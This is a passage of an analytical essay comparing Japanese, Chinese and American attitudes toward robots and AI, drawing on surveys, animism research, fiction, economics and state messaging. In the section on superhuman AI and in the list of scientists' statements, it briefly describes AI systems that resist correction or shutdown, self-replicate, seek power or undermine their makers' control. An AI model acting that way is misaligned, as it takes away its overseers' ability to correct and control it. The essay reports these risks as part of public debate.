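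*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, compared 731 people at American and Japanese universities. According to Diana and colleagues, the Japanese participants reported warmer feelings toward robots, but an implicit test showed a similar preference for humans in both countries. Koga and colleagues add that both groups associated robots with danger.

One possible explanation is that people who are unsure what they feel give the answer they think is popular. Japanese participants might repeat the image of a robot-loving nation without feeling any special warmth towards robots. But the test compares robots with humans, and a person can be fond of robots and still prefer people. The two nations' equal preference for humans therefore doesn't show that they find robots equally frightening.

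Small samples make all these conflicts harder to resolve. Koga and colleagues found that national samples in five earlier comparisons ranged from 20 to 400 people, with a median of 68. Participants may also have imagined different machines.

Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, showed that the gap between American and Japanese comfort with robots depends on the type of robot. In their first experiment, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese saw a picture of one of three home robots and rated how comfortable they would be with it from 0 to 10. Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with Jibo and Kuri, which look like machines. Both groups were less comfortable with Nadine, which has humanlike skin and hair, but the drop was larger among Americans (from about 7.2 to 4.9) than among the Japanese (from about 6.2 to 5.5).

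In the second experiment, the researchers labeled a photograph of a real woman as a human for some participants and as a robot for others. With the robot label, Americans rated their comfort at 4.6 and Japanese participants rated theirs at 5.7. The Japanese seem less disturbed than Americans by robots that resemble people, but this doesn't mean they like robots more in general.

### Do spirits and minds explain the difference?

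Techno-animism predicts this narrower result. If people believe that objects can have spirits, a lifelike robot should seem less like a violation of the natural order. Castelo and Sarvary found some support for this. Japanese participants gave an average of 2.9 on an 11-point scale when asked whether robots have a soul, compared with 0.7 for Americans. In the combined sample, people who saw robots as more lifelike were more comfortable with them. But nationality still predicted comfort after the researchers accounted for how lifelike people found robots, and they did not test how much of the national difference this perception explained.

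In their third experiment, when the researchers described Pepper as able to understand and express emotions, American comfort fell from 6.8 to 5.9 and Japanese comfort rose from 5.0 to 5.6. The two groups reacted in opposite ways, as techno-animism predicts, but the effect was too small to make the Japanese more comfortable than the Americans with the emotional version.

Psychologists in Canada tested the explanation more directly. They asked 360 Americans, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. The Chinese expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while the Americans ranked the chatbot last. Both Asian groups were more likely than the Americans to attribute human qualities to technology, and this tendency statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much the groups expected to enjoy the chatbot.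 It still did so when the psychologists added animism and exposure to technology to the analysis, but those two factors did not always help explain the difference.

This is the best evidence that attributing minds to machines explains some of the difference between countries. But the psychologists measured everything at the same time, so enjoying chatbots could also lead people to see minds in them. The results were also weaker for Japan. Participants read a person's conversation with either a chatbot or another human, after which the person reported feeling emotionally connected to their conversation partner. Chinese participants approved of both connections about equally, while Japanese participants, like Americans, approved less of the connection with the chatbot.

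An earlier study of students in Canada by the same psychologists suggests that upbringing matters but that animism may not be the reason. Students of East Asian descent expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students of European descent did, and those born outside Canada expected to enjoy it more than those born there. But the East Asian and European groups did not differ in animism.

Other comparisons have found similar differences but have not established the cause. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) reports that Chinese social media users treated chatbots and voice assistants more socially and emotionally than American users did, and suggests that techno-animism may encourage this. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports that people in countries culturally further from the United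 States tended to see a chatbot as more humanlike, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

Animism is more clearly connected to how people think robots should be treated. *Influence of Religion-Related Values on Moral Care for Robots*, a study of 3,781 people, found more moral concern for robots in Japan than in the United States. People in Japan with stronger animistic beliefs cared more about robots, while Americans who placed humans at the center of the world cared less.

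Nomura and colleagues found less support for a religious explanation. Personal commitment to religion was unrelated to attitudes toward humanoid robots in either country. The British also scored no higher than the Japanese on a group of questions that included whether developing such robots was blasphemous. If Christian ideas made humanoid robots seem like a transgression, the British should have scored higher.

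Koga and colleagues tested whether religion and stories were related to attitudes toward AI itself. They collected 1,818 responses in Japan in the summer of 2020, and 137 in Sweden, using a version of NARS they had rewritten to be about AI. They divided negative attitudes into three kinds: toward using AI, toward a future AI with feelings or a life of its own, and toward emotional relationships with AI. The table shows the correlations in Japan. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the factor had more negative attitudes, and zero means no relationship.

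| Factor | Using AI | Future AI with feelings or life | Emotional relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animistic beliefs | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Belief that popular culture portrays AI favorably | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Number of Japanese films and series selected | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Fear that AI will take one's work | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| General worry about work | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

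Animism was more common in Japan, where 44% of respondents attributed life to natural phenomena or artificial objects, compared with 26% in Sweden. But animists in Japan were slightly more negative about using AI and slightly less negative about emotional relationships with it. The belief that popular culture portrays AI favorably also had almost no relationship with attitudes. In Sweden, neither factor correlated significantly with any of the three attitudes, while fear of losing work to AI correlated at 0.32 with negative attitudes toward using it. Koga and colleagues concluded that individuals in the two countries were more alike than different.

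Correlations within a country can't show the effect of something everyone there shares. If nearly all Japanese people grew up with Doraemon and Astro Boy, those characters could make the whole nation calmer without making one Japanese person calmer than another. This is a fair objection to the result about popular culture, but a weaker one to the result about animism, because only about half of the Japanese respondents held animistic beliefs. The sample was also largely students and people interested in AI, so the correlations might be different in the general population.

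### Does robot fiction change attitudes?

People think fiction has influenced their views of robots. When Syrdal and colleagues asked people where their impressions of humanoid robots came from, about 80% of the Japanese and 87% of the British who answered named fiction, alone or together with factual sources. Yet the Japanese respondents were more negative about robots than the British. If friendlier stories had made them calmer, they should have been less negative, although differences in recruitment could have hidden the effect.

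Japanese respondents in Koga and colleagues' study selected an average of only 0.3 of the three Japanese titles on offer, which included *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, although most of them had probably seen *Doraemon*. The Japanese questionnaire asked people to choose works that would help in understanding how AI relates to Japanese culture and tradition, not works they had watched. The small correlations in the film results therefore can't show that growing up with these characters has no effect.

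Research outside Japan suggests that fiction can matter, but not always in the way the slogan about the Terminator implies. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), a survey of 379 older adults by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, found that those who remembered more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots, and that those who remembered sympathetic or humanlike ones had more positive attitudes. Koga and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden, where people who selected more Western films about AI were less negative about emotional relationships with it (a correlation of −0.26). These are again correlations, and people who already like robots probably watch more films about them.

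Martina Mara and Markus Appel avoided that problem with an experiment, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Visitors who read a short science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found the robot less eerie than visitors who had not read the story. This shows that a story can change a first impression, but not that the effect of a childhood comic lasts for decades.

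Frightening fiction may also affect how people feel. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. That opposition is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than anything in the studies of companion robots. But it is a political judgment, and someone can hold it without expecting autonomous weapons to cause human extinction.

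### Why liking robots need not reduce fear of superhuman AI

Most of the machines in these studies are robots in homes and shops, or chatbots that people talk to for company. The argument for existential risk is instead about a system that is more capable than its makers, pursues goals they did not intend, and can prevent them from correcting it. Such a system could be dangerous without having a face or hating anyone. A person can therefore be fond of a robot like Paro and still think that superhuman AI is likely to escape human control.

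Seeing a mind in a machine could even increase fear, because a robot with a will of its own may want something its owner does not. The Japanese respondents who were more willing to attribute minds and souls to robots were more comfortable with an emotional shop assistant, but nobody asked them about a machine that could refuse to be switched off. Moral concern for robots could also increase fear, because people who believe a robot can be wronged may also believe it could have reason to rebel, like the Blue Knight in *Astro Boy*.

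The best argument that warmth toward robots reduces worry about AI comes from general research on risk. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to judge its risks as lower, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks. Good feelings about robots could likewise make people judge the risks of superhuman AI as lower, but only if they think of the two as the same kind of thing. Nomura and colleagues doubted that accepting one type of robot leads people to accept even another type, because the relationship between attitudes toward humanoid robots and toward robots in general differed by country and age.

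Koga and colleagues' questions about a future AI with feelings or a life of its own come closest to testing this, and both animism and the perceived portrayal of AI had almost no relationship with the answers. But those questions are not about extinction. A statement in the original NARS, that robots will dominate society in the future, is much closer. Koga and colleagues included a version about AI in their questionnaire, and Nomura and colleagues included one about humanoid robots, but both teams left it out of their final scales because the answers did not fit neatly into a single group of attitudes.

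## Do economic hopes, media and state framing explain the polls better?

Economic hope explains China's excitement about AI much better than it explains Japan's calm. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77% of people in China expected AI to improve their country's economy, which gives them a reason to be excited about it. The share was 24% in both Japan and the United States, but the Japanese are only half as nervous as Americans, so something else must explain that difference.

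Japanese people may be less nervous about AI than Americans partly because fewer of them expect it to damage their economy. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were the most likely of any public surveyed to think that AI would make their economy worse. The same share of people in Japan and the US expected an improvement, so more people in Japan must have expected no change or had no opinion. That looks like indifference, which would fit Japan's low excitement as well as its low nervousness.

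Fear of job losses doesn't follow national differences in worry about AI very closely. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them in a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, conducted between February and June 2026. In South Korea, Australia and the United States, about seven in ten adults or more expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Yet in the other surveys, South Koreans are among the most enthusiastic about AI, while Americans and Australians are among the most nervous.

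Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, linked job fears to awareness of AI. People in rich countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and people who have heard a lot are more likely to think it will eliminate jobs. But Pew found that people in Japan had heard a lot about AI and were not especially concerned, which makes it harder to argue that awareness also produces general worry.

### Are poorer countries more hopeful?

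In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries were warier of AI than people in richer ones, so China's optimism does not reflect a general pattern among developing countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected AI mostly to harm people. More people expected harm than help in Southern Asia and in Northern, Eastern, and Central and Western Africa. Eastern Africa was the most pessimistic region, with 51% expecting harm.

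Pew's 2026 results seem to show the opposite, because people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026). But the World Risk Poll covered harm in general and predates ChatGPT. Both surveys could be right if hope is highest in countries that are neither very poor nor very rich, especially those that have grown quickly.

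China fits that description. Its output per person was about $14,000 in 2025, less than a sixth of the American figure, and Selina Xu writes in The Ideas Letter that some older people have gone from food ration coupons to mobile payments in one lifetime. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (2026), Wei also begins with young people's different economic outlooks and job prospects in the two countries. But present conditions can't be the whole reason, because China's youth unemployment rate is close to 17% and Xu thinks its job market is doing worse than America's. If economics makes young Chinese people hopeful, the cause is probably the growth they have already seen.

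Religion is another possible explanation for American pessimism in the World Risk Poll. In that poll, 58% of Americans called religion an important part of their daily lives, compared with 17% of people in Eastern Asia. Only 25% of religious Americans expected AI mostly to help, while 43% of other Americans did. If the United States had Eastern Asia's mix of religious and non-religious people, and each group kept its opinions, the share of Americans expecting AI mostly to help would rise from 32% to about 40%, still far below Eastern Asia's 57%. Religion could therefore account for at most about a third of the gap.

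### The "last bus"

Zilan Qian, writing in Asterisk, gives a darker reason for Chinese enthusiasm, which goes back to the mass layoffs of the late 1990s. The government let many state-owned companies restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the northeastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Laid-off workers often lost housing, medical care, schooling and pensions too, because state employers provided these. Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta in the south was booming, and many people concluded that the workers left behind were lazy or unskilled.

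The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left out for good. Qian thinks people saw English this way first, then coding in the late 2010s, and now AI. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026 retirees, housewives and office workers lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones.

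If Qian is right, people may adopt AI eagerly without trusting it. Her account fits the finding that people in China are both more excited and more nervous about AI than people in Japan. It fits the comparison with the United States less well, because people who adopt a technology out of fear should often say it makes them nervous, and people in China say so much less often than Americans.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, describes a similar feeling of compulsion among Americans in Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026). She says that AI is "forced upon them", or that they feel they have to accept it to keep their jobs. Americans and Chinese people may differ in what they think they can do about it. Qian points out that Americans who call for regulation or a pause believe they can still steer the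 technology, a choice that Chinese workers in the 1990s did not have. People who see no alternative may put their effort into adapting and complain less to pollsters.

Qian's explanation draws on history and anthropology, and it needs to be tested. One test would be to compare people in the northeast, where the layoffs were worst, with people in the Pearl River Delta. If she is right, northeasterners should be more anxious about AI even if they use it just as much. However, Qian believes the mentality has spread across regions and classes, so a small difference wouldn't prove her wrong.

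### What do people in China hear about AI?

In *The East-West AI divide* (The Star, first published in the New York Times in March 2026), the journalist Vivian Wang links Chinese optimism to how companies have used AI and how officials talk about it. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots help people avoid hospital lines, and most leading models are free. The government's "AI+" plan, announced in August 2025, aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials present it as a source of growth and a remedy for an aging workforce and unequal health care.

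They also tell the public that the state manages AI strictly. Some parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. Their trust in the regulator doesn't depend on stories about friendly robots or a belief in spirits in objects. It could disappear quickly after a serious accident, whereas an attitude rooted in childhood or religion should last longer.

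State media have also made the polls part of their message. In September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, a short item citing a survey in which most people in China were optimistic about AI. It suggests practical benefits, legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change as possible reasons. People who have read it already know that optimism is the usual answer when a pollster asks them.

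Studies of Chinese media give mixed evidence on how far the official view reaches. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2022), Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer compared articles on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing platform, with the online edition of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. They found that the discussion in both was largely favorable, and that technology companies were prominent on WeChat. But when Yishu Mao and Kristin Shi-Kupfer looked specifically for discussions of ethics on WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, they found scholars, journalists, people in the industry and ordinary users raising a broad range of concerns (*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, 2023). Readers who don't look for critical discussion will therefore see mostly favorable coverage.

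Censorship removes some of the remaining criticism. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) reports that the government has censored articles in which writers urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. After the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized a proposed national internet ID system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. China also has no independent labor unions, digital rights groups or parents' organizations that could turn private worries into a public campaign. Wang concludes that the lack of visible opposition is weak evidence of whether the public agrees.

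Her examples are about surveillance, foreign competition and culture, not extinction. They show that the state limits criticism of its own policies, but not that it suppresses warnings about superhuman AI. Censorship isn't necessary for enthusiasm either, since South Korea has a free press and an enthusiastic public.

Chinese people can openly discuss some worries about AI, such as scams and job losses, particularly when they present them as a matter of responsible government. Many discussed a court ruling that a company could not fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his work. In August 2026 the Associated Press reported on Chinese workers who fear being replaced (PBS News, *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, 2026). The government said in January that it would publish a plan to deal with AI's effect on employment.

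Official messages also have limited power. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a hopeful 1999 pop song about Windows 98 and the future, as "New Bot", but the remake was not a hit. People rushed to install OpenClaw despite several official warnings about its security. The warnings failed to reduce this enthusiasm, which suggests that the state did not create all of it.

Americans hear a very different message, much of it from the people who build AI. Elon Musk predicts that work will become optional, and the heads of the leading American laboratories publicly discuss superintelligence and its dangers. Yaqiu Wang contrasts them with Chinese founders such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who rarely gives interviews. Chinese executives saw Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanish from public view for years after he criticized financial regulators.

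This difference in media could explain why nervousness is so high across the English-speaking countries. Germans and Italians can watch dubbed films, but people in Sydney and Toronto can also follow interviews, podcasts and social media arguments about AI in their own language. Singapore is an exception, since its main working language is English but its people are optimistic. In data that Stanford HAI reports, 81% of Singaporeans also say they trust their government to regulate AI, against a global average of 54%.

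### Chinese scientists who warn of extinction

Several of China's leading AI scientists have signed some of the field's strongest warnings about existential risk, which we would not expect if Chinese culture prevented people from taking that risk seriously. Three of the best known are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

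- In May 2023 Zhang and Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Deltapoll put to the public in almost the same words later that year.
- In July 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.
- In March 2024 Yao, Zhang and a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
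- In May 2024 Yao and Zhang were among the authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in the journal Science. They wrote that unchecked development could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".
- In July 2025 Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in a statement from Shanghai, which said that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' control.
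- In October 2025 Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support.

The usual reply is that these men are unrepresentative. Yao grew up in Taiwan and spent decades at American universities, so he is a poor example of someone raised on mainland Chinese stories. Zhang earned his doctorate in Washington and worked for Microsoft. Western organizations drafted or helped organize most of the statements, and they invited people they already knew. Zeng is a better counterexample because he trained in Beijing, although he too works closely with international bodies.

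The reply is correct about the public, since a few signatures can't show how many Chinese people, or even Chinese scientists, fear extinction. But the claim that Chinese culture makes people immune to this fear is false if even a few people who grew up in China have it. American signatories are also unrepresentative of Americans. Like Hinton, these scientists have had long exposure to technical arguments about advanced AI, which most people in either country have not had. Xu's impression is also that human-level AI does not feel imminent to most people in China. Many may therefore be calm because they haven't considered the danger, and their views could change if they did.

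Chinese officials have considered the risk of humans losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which listed AI that seeks power and tries to take control from humans as a possible future risk. The Star reported that Xi Jinping told a meeting of Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". Yaqiu Wang notes that for the Chinese government "AI safety" includes ideological control and regime security, so Xi may have been thinking of social order as much as of superintelligence.

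### What has Japan's government told the public?

Japan's government has also promoted AI for years, with much less effect on the public mood. In January 2016 it adopted the goal of "Society 5.0", which would combine physical and digital systems to solve problems such as aging and labor shortages. Officials presented this as the next stage after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The plan continued the kind of promotion that household robots had received earlier.

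Japan became more involved in AI safety in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies and led the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers should consider serious dangers, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. That November, Japan and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognizing a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI.

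In February 2024 the government opened the Japan AI Safety Institute. Its evaluation guide, published that September, mostly covers more immediate problems, such as harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. Loss of human control is not one of its ten main headings. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote AI research and use. The law does not fine companies that ignore its principles. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, officials wrote in the December 2025 AI Basic Plan that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind".

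That sentence could have come from a Chinese official, but the Japanese public is far less excited about AI than the Chinese public, so official enthusiasm isn't enough to make the public enthusiastic. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article suggests three reasons for Japanese pessimism: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of using AI. In an OECD comparison, about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries. Many people who don't use AI say they don't need it or don't know how to use it.

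All three reasons help explain why the Japanese are unenthusiastic, but the first two make their calm more puzzling, because people who expect little from the economy and distrust the institutions that promote AI ought to be nervous, as many Americans are. Trust may matter less than it seems. In a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, trust in institutions and in science news was only weakly related to whether people thought AI was good for society, and which economy they lived in explained just 5% to 7% of the variation.

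Low use is a more promising explanation for both attitudes, because someone who rarely meets an AI product has little reason to feel excited or nervous about it. It would also explain why Japanese nervousness has risen steadily since 2023, as companies and schools adopted the technology. The foundation's article argues the opposite, that unfamiliarity makes AI seem riskier, and notes that pessimism can also discourage people from trying it. Surveys that followed the same people before and after they began using AI could show which explanation is right.

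None of this shows what Japanese people think about extinction, and Japanese experts disagree about the risk. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who later chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, wrote in a 2015 bestseller that intelligence is different from life, and that a machine without the drives of a living thing would have no wish to conquer humanity. His argument does not depend on Astro Boy or Shinto, and the French-American computer scientist Yann LeCun makes much the same one. But Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, thinks superintelligence may escape human control, and he studies how people could survive alongside it if it does.
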